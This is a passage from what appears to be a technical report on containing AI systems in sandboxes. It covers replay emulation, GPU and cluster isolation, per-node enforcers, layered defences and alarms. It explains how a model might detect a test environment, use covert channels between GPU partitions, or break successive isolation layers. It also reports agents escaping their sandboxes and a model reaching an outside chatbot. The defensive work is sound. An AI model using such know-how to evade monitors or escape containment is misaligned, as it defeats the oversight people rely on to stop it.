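The emulator follows a slightly different rule, f′. Wherever f′ would give the wrong result, V2E logs the actual change in state, Δ<sub>i</sub> = S<sub>i</sub> − S<sub>i−1</sub>. At each step of the replay, V2E adds Δ<sub>i</sub> to the previous state if the log contains it, and otherwise applies f′. The whole replay is correct if it starts in the right state and every step is correct.

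This requires knowing where f′ goes wrong, and no general procedure can determine whether two such rules are the same. Yan and colleagues therefore sorted operations by how hard they are to imitate:

| Operation | What V2E does during replay |
|---|---|
| Moving data, jumps, whole-number arithmetic | Emulates it |
| Interrupts, device input, clock readings | Supplies the recorded input |
| Processor errors, system registers, processor identification | Applies the recorded change |
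| Floating-point and vector arithmetic | Runs it on the real processor |

V2E recorded and replayed all 14 samples that had resisted TEMU. Each recording covered up to two minutes and was at most 55 megabytes after compression. Replaying one took less than 80 seconds, but producing a complete list of its instructions took up to 2 hours and 20 minutes.

Recording slowed some programs much more than others. Internet Explorer took 13.8 seconds instead of 2.5 to start and load a page, about 5.5 times as long. A test with a rootkit (malware that hides in the kernel) took 52 seconds instead of 3, about 17 times as long, because control kept passing between the rootkit and the rest of the kernel.

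Yan and colleagues compared V2E with single-stepping, in which KVM interrupts the guest after every instruction. A loop of 8 million instructions took 0.008 seconds normally and 25 seconds with single-stepping, more than 3,000 times as long. V2E recorded the same loop with negligible delay and replayed it in 0.3 seconds. It took 48 seconds to produce a complete list of the instructions, but the 25 seconds for single-stepping did not include recording anything. V2E has the advantage of doing this work after the program has finished, when it cannot affect the program's behaviour.

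V2E was a prototype with limits that matter for AI. It supported guests with only one processor core, and an error in its emulation of a common instruction could spoil a replay. V2E could also occasionally confuse two moments at which the processor's registers held the same values. A hostile program could exploit this confusion, or slow the recorder by causing a very large number of exits.

### Current tools

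Most emulators for whole-system analysis now build on QEMU, as Llorente-Vazquez and colleagues found. DECAF offers taint tracking, PANDA records and replays a whole machine, and PyREBox lets analysts write their tools in Python. *Themis* (2026) compares several systems for deterministic replay and adds a new one:

| System | Where the code runs | What it can repeat |
|---|---|---|
| QEMU, PANDA, Simics | An emulated or simulated machine | The whole machine, as the software models it |
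| rr | A real processor | Individual programs |
| Antithesis | A platform designed to remove chance events | Any run, because the platform leaves nothing to chance |
| Themis | A hypervisor directly on the hardware | The whole physical machine, checked by comparing all of its memory and disk |

A replay in an emulator can be consistent and still differ from how the program runs on real hardware. If a program fails only because of a real device's timing, the emulator may never reproduce the failure. VMware sold a recorder for ordinary virtual machines that slowed them down by only about 5%. It supported just one virtual processor, and VMware later withdrew it.

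### What a one-hour test costs

The measured slowdowns give a rough idea of how long a test would take if it normally kept a processor busy for an hour:

| Method | Slowdown | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| VMware's recorder | 1.05 times | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| V2E recording, browser | 5.5 times | 5.5 hours |
| QEMU, whole-number arithmetic | About 8 times | 8 hours |
| V2E recording, rootkit | 17 times | 17 hours |
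| QEMU, floating-point arithmetic | About 20 times | 20 hours |
| Bochs | About 240 to 600 times | 10 to 25 days |
| Single-stepping under KVM | Over 3,000 times | Over 4 months |
| V2E, complete list of instructions | About 6,000 times | 8 months |

The QEMU rows take Bellard's slowdowns of 4 and 10 times for a single program and double them for a complete machine, and the Bochs row multiplies both results by 30. All three rows use measurements from 2005, so a laboratory should measure its own programs before relying on these figures. At a dollar per machine-hour, the same test would cost $8 in QEMU and about $6,000 with a complete list of instructions.

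In 2017, Babcock and colleagues listed instruction-level virtualization among measures that keep costs within the same order of magnitude. The first three rows fit that description, but detailed analysis clearly doesn't.

An agent's overall slowdown is often smaller than the table's figures because the agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. If a one-hour run includes five minutes of integer computation, QEMU stretches that part to 40 minutes and the whole run to 95. Parallel work slows down more when QEMU counts instructions for a recording, because QEMU then runs all of the guest's processor cores in turn on a single host core. A build that normally uses eight cores therefore loses the speedup from running in parallel, in addition to the slowdown from emulation.

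### When the program notices

A program can often detect that it is running in an emulator because operations take unusual amounts of time and rare errors behave differently. V2E hides many of these signs by running the program on a real processor, and it adjusts the guest's clock to hide the time spent recording. A program that can check a clock outside the guest may still detect the delay.

A model may behave well in a test only because it has recognised the test. The results would then be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, however accurate the logs were. Yan and colleagues argued that detecting a virtual machine gives malware little information, because so many ordinary servers are virtual machines. The same applies to AI agents, many of which normally work in virtual machines. Full processor emulation is much rarer outside development and research, so an agent that detects it has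 a better reason to suspect a test.

Recording the run in an ordinary virtual machine and analysing it later would avoid much of this problem. It would not hide other clues, such as the names and files that the UK AI Security Institute's agent used to work out where it was.

### Short scripts and large models

Emulation suits short programs written by agents. A script that needs 10 milliseconds of floating-point arithmetic would take about 200 milliseconds in QEMU, a small delay compared with the model's reply time. If the script does something suspicious, the tester can replay it and examine every instruction. Starting each run from a snapshot avoids booting the guest operating system in the emulator, which is slow.

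Training or running a large model this way is impractical. These jobs consist mostly of floating-point arithmetic, which QEMU handles especially slowly. At a 20-fold slowdown, a job that takes 30 days on ordinary processors would take about 600 days. In practice, training also relies on graphics processors, and QEMU does not emulate the ones used for AI. If the operator gives the guest a real one, its calculations run directly on that hardware, where the emulator cannot monitor them.

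## GPUs and clusters

Every kind of sandbox, including the emulator, loses some control when a program needs a real graphics processor (GPU). Babcock and colleagues called this a major consideration in 2017 because GPU drivers have a very complicated attack surface and unavoidably need low-level access to hardware. They expected the main difficulty to be adapting sandboxes to clusters of connected machines.

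### From a Python script to the GPU

Suppose a Python script multiplies two large tables of numbers on an NVIDIA GPU. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, describe the layers that handle such a job:

1. The script calls NVIDIA's CUDA libraries, which run in the script's own process and need no special rights. They send requests to the driver through a system call named `ioctl`.
2. The driver runs in the host's kernel, so it has full control of the machine. It reserves memory on the GPU and writes the page tables that determine which part of that memory the script can use.
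3. The driver sets up a command queue in memory that the process shares with the GPU. The libraries can then add most commands to the queue without a system call.
4. The GPU copies the tables of numbers from the machine's main memory by itself. Engineers call this direct memory access (DMA), and the main processor's page tables do not restrict it.
5. The GPU does the multiplication. Its memory management unit enforces the GPU's page tables, while a small control processor manages the device with privileged firmware.

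A seccomp filter can check the number of an `ioctl` command but cannot follow the pointer to the command's data, and it does not run when the libraries write to the queue.

Babcock and colleagues objected in 2016 that GPUs shared memory with the host but lacked the protection mechanisms of ordinary processors. Current GPUs have their own page tables, but these protect only the GPU's memory, so the host needs a separate mechanism to protect its main memory from the GPU.

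### Limiting which memory a device can touch

An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) sits between devices and main memory and translates the addresses that devices use. It does for a device what the second-level page table does for a guest. Suppose a guest's page 40 is page 9,120 of main memory. When the guest's driver tells the GPU to fetch data from page 40, the IOMMU uses its table to translate the address to page 9,120. If the driver requests page 41 and the table has no entry for it, the IOMMU blocks the access.

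The IOMMU can separate devices only if their traffic passes through it. Devices that can exchange data directly form one group, and the operator must assign the whole group to the same guest. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes virtual machines in which each GPU has its own group.

Looking up every address would be slow, so some GPUs keep a cache of recent translations. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) explain in *PAGE404* that such a GPU can then send physical memory addresses without another IOMMU lookup. The host has to trust the GPU to use only the translations it received. The IOMMU checks where a device writes but not what it writes, so the driver still has to treat data from the GPU as untrusted.

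### Five ways to give a sandbox a GPU

| Method | What the sandbox shares with others | What must work correctly | Reset after a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS container with the host's driver | The host's kernel, the driver and often the GPU | All of these, and the tool that connects the GPU | Deleting the OS container frees its GPU memory but leaves the driver running. |
| gVisor with filtered driver calls | The driver, often the GPU, and less of the host's kernel | gVisor, the permitted driver functions and the GPU | As above |
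| Whole GPU in a virtual machine | The host, but not the GPU | The hypervisor, the IOMMU and the GPU's firmware | The host resets the GPU, but its firmware stays. |
| Partition of a GPU | Parts of the chip, and often the driver | The GPU's internal boundaries, and any shared driver | The operator deletes the partition while the others keep running. |
| Confidential-computing mode | The host, but usually not the GPU | The main processor, the GPU and their firmware; also the hypervisor and IOMMU, to protect the host | The host resets the GPU, and a reboot is safer. |

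Giving an OS container access to the host's GPU driver is the simplest way to let it use the GPU, and programs run at nearly full speed. But a flaw in the driver can give the script control of the host. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) accepts this risk in a sandbox for coding agents because the laptop GPU it uses doesn't support partitioning. The sandbox gives the agent GPU access only for the length of a session.

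The tools that connect GPUs to OS containers have had serious flaws too. *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon*, by Edera, which sells isolation software, cites 2024 flaws in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit that let a malicious image escape to the host. Wiz, the security company that found them, disclosed another critical flaw in the toolkit in July 2025 that also allowed escape to the host.

gVisor puts a filter in front of the host's driver, much as Babcock and colleagues suggested in 2017 when they proposed validating and limiting GPU calls. gVisor's *GPU Support* describes what happens when the script makes an `ioctl` call. gVisor copies the call's data into its own memory, translates any pointers and file numbers, and makes the call to the host's driver itself. It forwards only the calls on its list, which the developers compiled by running many GPU programs. By default it does not expose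 the driver's graphics and video functions.

The overhead is negligible for jobs that spend their time on the GPU, because gVisor forwards requests without imitating the driver. For the same reason, a flaw in a permitted driver function remains exploitable. gVisor also doesn't check the memory that the GPU copies by itself. It has to handle each driver version's exact request format, which NVIDIA can change between releases. An operator may therefore have to wait for gVisor to support a driver with a security fix, although such fixes are especially important here.

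When a host passes a whole GPU to a virtual machine, it attaches the GPU to a small placeholder driver called vfio-pci, and the guest's kernel loads the real driver. A flaw in the real driver therefore exposes only the guest at first. NVIDIA also uses vfio-pci for the switches that connect its GPUs. In 2014 tests on older GPUs, passthrough under KVM reduced speed by at most about 2%. A bigger drawback is that a script occupies the whole GPU the entire time it runs, even if it needs it for only one minute in ten.

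GPU passthrough also rules out some of the smallest hypervisors. The virtual machines in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* could not run on a minimal hypervisor, partly because some needed GPUs. An operator who needs a GPU may therefore have to accept a hypervisor that exposes more device code than Firecracker does.

Partitioning lets several sandboxes use one GPU at the same time. NVIDIA's version, Multi-Instance GPU, gives each partition a fixed share of the processors and memory. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that partitions on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU, still shared hardware that tracks memory use. Programs in separate partitions could use this hardware as a covert channel to pass data at about 8,500 bits per second. One user could also identify, with about 90% accuracy, which language model another was running.

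NVIDIA replied that the leak was coarse and not a security issue. The channel is too slow to steal a large model's weights, but it could carry 3,000 characters of text in less than three seconds. Two AI tests that must not communicate should therefore not run on partitions of the same GPU. In this experiment, the OS containers using the partitions also shared a driver. Another NVIDIA product gives each guest its own driver, but it doesn't support Arm-based systems such as the GH200.

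### Confidential computing

Confidential computing mainly prevents a host and its administrators from reading or changing what runs in a virtual machine. This helps a company that runs its model on somebody else's computers. It does not by itself stop software in the virtual machine from attacking the host, which is what a sandbox is meant to do.

NVIDIA's version of confidential computing encrypts data and commands on their way to the GPU, and traffic between GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that it needs a confidential virtual machine on the main processor, and that the GPU must keep data unencrypted in its own memory during calculations. NVIDIA has published too little about the design for outsiders to evaluate it easily.

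Asad and Grunseid (2026) of the company Confidential.ai, in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much confidential computing slows AI models on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Running a model took 1–3% longer with suitable settings but 30–40% longer with unsuitable ones. Training on all eight GPUs took 10–13% longer.

Much of the avoidable slowdown came from sending commands one at a time. In confidential mode, each command took 15.7 microseconds to send instead of 3.45. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded the commands once and sent them as a batch, confidential mode made the step only 4% longer. Batching doesn't reduce the slowdown in training, which comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs.

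Confidential mode also makes testing harder. It restricts precise timers and blocks profiling tools, because these could leak protected data, so a tester can observe less of what the GPU does. Earlier jobs sometimes left a GPU in a state that slowed down the next one. One test showed an overhead of 16% when the true figure was 2%, so Asad and Grunseid recommend rebooting before each measurement.

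### Bit flips in GPU memory

RowHammer, the hardware glitch that Babcock and colleagues mentioned in 2016, also affects some GPUs. It lets a program change bits in memory that the program has no permission to write. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated it on the A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. Such changes can severely reduce a model's accuracy. Lin and colleagues showed in 2026 that an ordinary user's program on the same type of GPU could gain full control of the host, even with the IOMMU switched on.

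The GPU in that test had error correction switched off. Error correction detects and repairs many changed bits, but it can slow these GPUs by up to 10% and uses about 6% of their memory. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default. Switching it on is still sensible, but *GPUThor* (2026) extends the attack to GPUs with error correction.

All three attacks target GDDR6 memory. When Lin and colleagues wrote, nobody had demonstrated RowHammer on the high-bandwidth memory in the large server GPUs that AI companies mostly use. A laboratory that runs hostile code on a workstation GPU should assume the host may also be compromised and should keep nothing valuable on it.

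### What connects the machines in a cluster

In the data centres that Guo and Tomlinson describe, NVLink connects GPUs within a rack and networks such as InfiniBand connect the racks. GPUs that train a model together constantly exchange updates. To save time they use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine's network card read or write another machine's memory. Suppose node A sends an update to node B:

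1. On each node, a process asks the kernel to register a block of memory with the network card.
2. Node B gives node A the address of its block and an access key.
3. The process on node A puts a command in a queue that it shares with its network card.
4. Node A's card sends the data, and node B's card writes them into the registered block.

With remote direct memory access (RDMA), the operating-system kernels control only memory registration and other set-up. A sandbox can block a program from using RDMA, but if it allows RDMA, the individual transfers bypass seccomp filters and egress proxies. Sending them through a proxy would remove RDMA's speed advantage. The network's switches can still limit which machines a job may contact.

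Shared storage can link sandboxes that have no network connection to each other. For example, one job may save a checkpoint that another loads. Some model file formats can contain code that runs when the file loads, so a compromised job could attack a later one. Operators can reduce this risk with read-only datasets, separate output folders and formats that hold only numbers.

Schedulers such as Slurm and Kubernetes assign jobs to machines, and they usually run a privileged service on every node. An attacker who controls the scheduler can start jobs anywhere in the cluster, no matter how well the sandboxes separate existing jobs. A job should therefore not hold credentials that let it submit other jobs.

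### An enforcer on every node

Babcock and colleagues proposed running a high-privilege enforcer beside a low-trust AI process on each node. They gave no detailed design, but for a training job it could work like this:

1. Before the job starts, the enforcer on each node checks which program will run and which GPUs, folders and other nodes it may use.
2. It configures the IOMMU, RDMA and storage to match, and the AI process cannot change these settings.
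3. During the job, it decides on requests for files and new connections and sends its log to another machine.
4. If a tripwire goes off on one node, the enforcers stop the job on all of them, because the rest of the AI is still running.

The enforcers need their own network for the last step, or the AI could block or forge the order to stop. They also have to be very reliable. Guo and Tomlinson warn that a single failed node can halt a training run that takes weeks. If each enforcer crashed only once in ten years, a cluster of 1,000 nodes would still have a crash about every four days.

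An enforcer that runs as an ordinary process beside the AI depends on the same kernel, so a kernel flaw could defeat it. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adapting OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents. OpenShell's enforcer is a supervisor that checks an agent's network requests and adds credentials. Airlock runs the agent and the supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines, so the hardware isolates them from each other and from the host.

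When the agent opens a file or a connection, the request reaches the supervisor's machine through memory that only the two virtual machines share. The supervisor's machine checks the request, logs it and carries it out. Even if the agent takes over its own kernel, it has no other disk or network device. Airlock can also record log entries in an outside ledger, which would reveal later changes to them if the agent took over the supervisor as well. Airlock does not prevent an agent from misusing a service it may contact, and some covert channels remain.

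In tests on an Arm development board that approximates the required hardware, Airlock reduced file performance by less than 15% and network throughput by 51–70%. This would barely slow a typical agent but would severely slow a training job. Airlock's virtual devices handle only files and network sockets, so it can serve as an enforcer for an agent's tools but not for a GPU cluster.

The enforcer could also run on a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor. NVIDIA presents its BlueField DPUs as a security layer on every node that works independently of the host. *NVIDIA adds security features to Vera BlueField-4 STX* (Mitchell, 2026) lists file access control and network isolation among their functions. WWT, a company that installs such systems, notes that NVLink and InfiniBand traffic does not pass through the DPU. In a cluster that uses both, the DPU can control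 a job's access to storage and the outside world but not the traffic between its GPUs. That may be enough if the operator treats all the job's nodes as one sandbox and relies on the switches to keep other jobs out.

### What SL5 and NIST's draft ask for

The SL5 draft puts an air gap around the whole network but still assumes that an attacker may control the host inside it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want the AI chips in weight enclaves to protect themselves. Each chip must be able to block the host from reading its memory, decrypt data only internally and encrypt results before the host can read them. The chips must also verify each other's identity without relying on the host and encrypt everything they exchange.

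These measures mainly protect the model from attackers, while the 2017 enforcer is meant to confine it. Requiring enclave chips to run only signed code helps with both, because it would also stop an AI from running GPU programs it had written itself. The AI might still combine permitted operations to leak data, and Thiergart and colleagues say current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs also rely on the main processor to isolate their memory. New hardware features take years to develop, so the draft urges AI companies to approach chip makers early.

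Guo and Tomlinson's draft for NIST is less specific. It divides a data centre into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management. It recommends confidential computing and "zero trust", under which every user, device and program must continuously prove its identity and permissions, even inside the network. Storage servers could check each file request this way, which would do part of the enforcer's job. Zero trust is much harder to apply to RDMA, where no program inspects individual transfers.

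### When only the tools are in the sandbox

Most agents' sandboxes don't need a GPU or a cluster, because the model runs elsewhere. Even an agent whose harness runs in the sandbox can reach the model over the network. According to NVIDIA, an agent in OpenShell sends its requests to a fixed local address and a router forwards them to the model's server, so the agent doesn't need the server's real address or credentials.

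The GPU driver and RDMA are then outside the sandbox's attack surface, although the service that accepts requests for the model is still in it. The sandbox fits on one machine, so the operator can use Firecracker and delete the microVM after each task.

An agent that writes GPU programs or trains small models does need a GPU for its own code. So do the AI-run experiments that the SL5 draft keeps outside its weight enclaves. For an experiment that fits on one GPU, the safest of the five methods is usually a virtual machine with a whole GPU, on a server that shares no fast interconnect with the model's cluster. An experiment that needs hundreds of GPUs has all the problems of securing a cluster, and every node also runs code that an AI wrote.

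## Why sandboxes of different categories are combined

Each category of sandbox has weak points that another can cover. An air gap does not restrict what a program does on its own machine, a seccomp filter depends on the host's kernel, and a virtual machine depends on device code with a long record of flaws. Defence in depth means putting several protections in an attacker's way, so that the target stays safe when one of them fails. Babcock and colleagues based their 2017 advice on this practice. Their argument has three steps:

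1. Every sandbox has flaws that nobody has found yet.
2. Sandboxes in the same category tend to share strengths and limitations.
3. A second layer from a different category therefore usually adds more protection than a second layer from the same one.

The evidence for the first step has grown since 2017. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested its own containment in autumn 2026 and then contributed security patches to the Linux kernel, Docker's Moby, gVisor and Kata Containers. Kata Containers runs OS containers inside small virtual machines, so the patches covered several different kinds of sandbox. Babcock and colleagues thought people could probably find every flaw that was easy enough for a human to find, but saw no reason to think that any of these products would withstand an AI more intelligent than humans.

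The virtual machine monitors QEMU, Cloud Hypervisor and Firecracker have different device code, but on Linux all three normally rely on KVM, so one flaw in KVM could defeat any of them. Putting one virtual machine inside another creates another problem, because the outer hypervisor then needs the complicated code for nested virtualization.

However, the categories are only a rough guide to whether two layers are likely to fail together. QEMU as an emulator and QEMU with KVM belong to different categories but share virtual devices. gVisor and a plain seccomp filter both count as process sandboxing, although gVisor handles most system calls in its own code. To judge the risk, an operator has to check which code, hardware and people both layers depend on.

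### The arithmetic of common causes

Suppose a sandbox has two layers, and each fails during a test with probability 0.1 (an invented figure). If the failures are independent, meaning that one layer's failure does not change the other's chance of failing, both layers fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several layers at once. Suppose a fifth of each layer's failures are of this kind. The common fault then occurs with probability 0.02, and each layer fails for its own reasons with probability 0.08. The probability that both fail is about

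0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264.

Adding a third layer with the same weakness changes only the second term, giving 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 0.0205. No number of such layers could bring the total below 0.02, because the common fault defeats them all.

Now suppose the layers are less alike and only a fiftieth of their failures have a common cause. Two layers then fail together with probability 0.002 + 0.098², or about 0.0116. In this example, two dissimilar layers are therefore safer than any number of similar ones.

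| Share of failures with a common cause | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0100 | 0.0010 |
| A fiftieth | 0.0116 | 0.0029 |
| A fifth | 0.0264 | 0.0205 |

Common causes of failure matter even more when the individual layers are reliable. If each layer failed with probability 0.01, two independent layers would fail together with probability 0.0001. If a fifth of each layer's failures had a common cause, that probability would be about 0.0021, which is 21 times as high, compared with 2.6 times in the original example. An operator who has already hardened each layer should next look for causes of failure that the layers share.

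### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Independence is harder to achieve than it may seem. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several people write the same program separately, then choosing each answer by a vote among the versions. The method works best if different versions fail on different inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

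Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to 27 students at two universities. Each student separately wrote a program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs.

Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, at least two would have failed together on about 126 inputs, roughly a tenth as many.

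Some parts of the problem were harder than others, so students made mistakes in the same places without copying from each other. For example, some versions compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is valid in exact arithmetic, but it could give the wrong answer at the limited precision that the specification required.

Differences in difficulty between inputs are enough to make versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose half of all inputs are easy and no version ever fails on them, while each version fails on a hard input with probability 0.2, independently of the others. Each version then fails on 10% of inputs overall. Two versions fail together with probability 0.5 × 0.2², or 0.02, which is twice the 0.01 expected if their failures were independent across all inputs.

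The experiment supports the second step of the 2017 argument. Two hypervisors solve the same problem, so their developers may well make mistakes in the same places. The experiment is weaker evidence about sandboxes from different categories, because those do different jobs. A WebAssembly runtime checks memory addresses, a seccomp filter checks system call numbers, and a hypervisor maintains page tables.

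Even so, an operator can't assume that tools from different categories have no flaws in common. The race between checking a request and carrying it out defeated systrace, and the designers of gVisor, Sandlock and virtual disks all had to guard against it.

### An attacker who keeps trying

Knight and Leveson chose their inputs at random. A program that fails on one input in a million is almost perfect on random inputs, but an attacker can search for that input and use it every time.

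For a sandbox, the invented figure of 0.1 is therefore best read as the probability that an attacker finds a usable flaw before the test ends. It depends on how long and how hard the attacker searches, and a longer search raises it for every layer. If extra time raised it from 0.1 to 0.5 per layer, the probability that two independent layers both fail would rise from 0.01 to 0.25, even if the layers were entirely dissimilar.

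Models get further in an attack when they can search for longer. In tests cited by *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), Folkerts and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had models up to Claude Opus 4.6 attack a corporate network. Each tenfold increase in computing power during the attack added roughly the same amount of progress, with no plateau. The best run completed 22 of 32 steps on a budget of 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. OpenAI's tests of its own containment used hundreds of billions of tokens across many agents, thousands of times as many as that run. Kitson reports that some of those agents escaped from their sandboxes.

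Layers help more against such an attacker if it can't keep its progress. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of breaking a given layer, another invented figure. If the attacker can break the first layer, stay there and work on the second, it needs 10 + 10 = 20 attempts on average. If the operator notices every broken layer and restarts from a clean sandbox, the attacker has to break both layers in the same run, which takes 100 runs on average.

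This is why Babcock and colleagues wanted to combine layers with intrusion detection. Detection makes failed attempts risky for an AI and stops it from escaping gradually. Resetting the sandbox must also remove any notes the agent has left for later runs. If the test is part of training, a reset may not be enough, because the model itself may retain what it learned.

### What can defeat dissimilar layers together

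**Processor leaks.** A processor saves time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Cached data arrive sooner, so a program that measures the delay may learn something about data it isn't allowed to read. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, work this way. They can cross the boundaries of a language runtime, a kernel or a hypervisor because all three run on the same processor.

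Cooperating programs can also use the cache as a covert channel. *Agent是关不住的* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, explains that microVMs on the same host have separate workspaces but still share the cache. Processor and kernel updates can prevent some guesses and clear leftover traces when the processor switches between programs. Reserving whole processor cores for one sandbox removes some of the sharing. The most thorough remedy is to run programs on separate machines if they must not learn anything from each other. Processor leaks expose data but do not let a program change it, so keeping passwords and keys off the machine also limits the damage.

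RowHammer works because memory chips store bits as electric charges in tightly packed cells. Very frequent use of one row of cells can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows and change bits there. This happens in the chip itself, so it bypasses every sandbox's permission checks. Error correction helps, and so does refreshing the charges more often. Some newer chips also track heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours. None of these measures gives complete protection, so the safest remedy is a separate machine.

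**A shared host kernel.** The same kernel enforces namespaces, seccomp, Landlock and control groups, so they are not four independent layers. E2B, a company that sells sandboxes based on microVMs, gives the example of Copy Fail, a Linux flaw disclosed in 2026. The kernel keeps copies of recently used files in memory and shares them between all the OS containers on a host. Copy Fail let one container alter those copies for the others. The files on disk stayed intact, so checking only the disk would not have revealed the change. Operators can install the fix and remove kernel features they don't need. Running each sandbox in its own microVM would usually contain future flaws of this type as well.

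**Shared services and credentials.** If several sandboxes use the same package server, a flaw in it can let an AI system get past all of their boundaries, whatever technology they use. A password that works in more than one place can have the same effect. Developers can address these problems by removing the service or giving each sandbox a restricted copy, and by issuing credentials that expire quickly and work for only one task. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had revoked and replaced the affected credentials and begun replacing credentials more widely as a precaution.

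One operator often configures several layers, so one mistaken assumption can weaken all of them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes many accidental gaps to human error, to people who change a system without knowing what its security depends on, and to seemingly unrelated changes that add up over days or weeks. Different people can review different layers, and an automatic test can check each layer before every run. The software should also refuse to start if a layer is missing. Sandlock does this, but Claude Code does not by default.

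### One tool inside four layers

Suppose an agent has a tool that turns customers' documents into plain text. The converter is an old library written in C, and some of the documents may be malicious. From the outside in, an operator could confine it like this:

1. **Restricted network.** A gateway on a separate machine lets the host contact only the server that stores the documents.
2. **MicroVM.** A Firecracker microVM on the host holds the documents for this job and no credentials. A small program in the guest fetches them before the conversion starts.
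3. **Seccomp.** Inside the guest, a WebAssembly runtime runs as a separate process. Its filter lets it use files that are already open, manage memory and exit.
4. **WebAssembly.** The converter runs as a module that can call only two outside functions, one to read the document and one to write the text.

In 2016, Babcock and colleagues described such layers by what an attacker can reach. The attack surface of an outer layer should become accessible only after the inner layers have failed. If a malicious document exploits a bug in the C library, the attacker controls the converter but still has only its two functions. To get further, the attacker has to break the WebAssembly layer first:

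| Layer that fails | What the attacker gains | What the next layer still guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| WebAssembly | Native code in the runtime's process | Seccomp blocks new connections, new programs and unopened files. |
| Seccomp, through a flaw in the guest's kernel | The whole guest | The microVM limits the attacker to the guest's memory and virtual devices. |
| MicroVM | The Firecracker process, and with further flaws the host | The gateway lets the host contact only the document server. |
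| Restricted network | A route to the internet | No sandbox remains. The operator has to rely on alarms and on having kept valuable data off the host. |

The table depends on several choices that are easy to get wrong, such as putting the gateway on separate hardware. If the gateway were a firewall program on the host, an attacker who took over the host could switch it off, and the outermost layer would be lost along with the microVM. The other three layers share hardware, so a processor leak or a memory disturbance could affect all of them at once.

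The operator should also give the converter no network function, not even a restricted one. Otherwise the converter could send requests to the gateway from inside all the other layers, and an attacker could probe the gateway without first breaking any of them.

The converter's output bypasses every layer because its text goes back to the harness, where the model reads it. Babcock and colleagues noted in 2016 that such routes through an AI's outputs reduce the container's effective depth, which makes them more important to defend. The operator could run the output parser in a separate sandbox and require approval for anything the model does next with its other tools.

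Counting layers also overstates the protection against some threats. Red Hat (2026) recommends combining two products for coding agents. NVIDIA's OpenShell can catch an agent that sends data out but can't stop an attack on the kernel. Red Hat's own sandboxed containers use a microVM, which isolates attacks on the kernel but does not filter network traffic. Together they cover more threats than either does alone, but only one layer protects against each threat, so multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 would be wrong here.

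The same check is useful in the four-layer example. A kernel attack from the converter has to pass several boundaries before it reaches the host. But if a flaw in the program that fetches documents sends one customer's files to the wrong place, only the gateway can block the transfer, because WebAssembly and the runtime's filter don't apply. The operator should therefore list the protections against each threat separately instead of counting the layers.

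### Where alarms belong

An attacker who has taken over a layer can usually switch off its alarms, so Babcock and colleagues recommended putting detection in the outer layers, where an AI would find it harder to notice and avoid. In the example, the guest's kernel can report a blocked system call, but an attacker may take over that kernel next. The report therefore has to reach the host at once, and the host should forward it to another machine.

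A request blocked by an outer layer often means that the layer inside it has failed. The converter has no function for opening a network connection, so its runtime should never request one. If the seccomp filter blocks such a request, either an attacker has broken the WebAssembly layer or somebody has misconfigured it. The operator should stop the tool either way. A connection from the microVM to an unknown server is also a strong warning.

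Alarms are less clear for a general coding agent, which may try dozens of blocked websites while installing ordinary software. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2017 that developers might ignore or disable tripwires that seem to produce false alarms. Narrow permissions help here too, because they make an attack easier to distinguish from normal work.

Decoys produce few false alarms because no legitimate task needs them. For example, an operator can leave a fake password in the guest and set an alarm to go off whenever anything uses it. The 2017 paper suggested studying how decoys could be used to build fake escape paths with tripwires, and OpenAI's 2026 plan includes "deception-based tripwires".

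The operator must also be able to act on an alarm quickly. In September 2026, a gap in the network configuration let one of OpenAI's models contact an outside chatbot, and the manual stop came about two and a half hours after the alarm was confirmed, according to 虎嗅网. The company then suspended tool-based training and testing of its strongest models for 11 days. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI's research systems can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and that they stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. An agent that makes ten attempts a minute would make 1,500 in two and a half hours but only about six in 35 seconds.

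The order to stop should come from outside the layers that the attacker may control. In the example, the host can end the microVM without relying on the guest. If the host itself may be compromised, somebody has to cut its power or network from another machine. Saving a copy of the guest's memory before the shutdown helps investigators.

### What another layer costs

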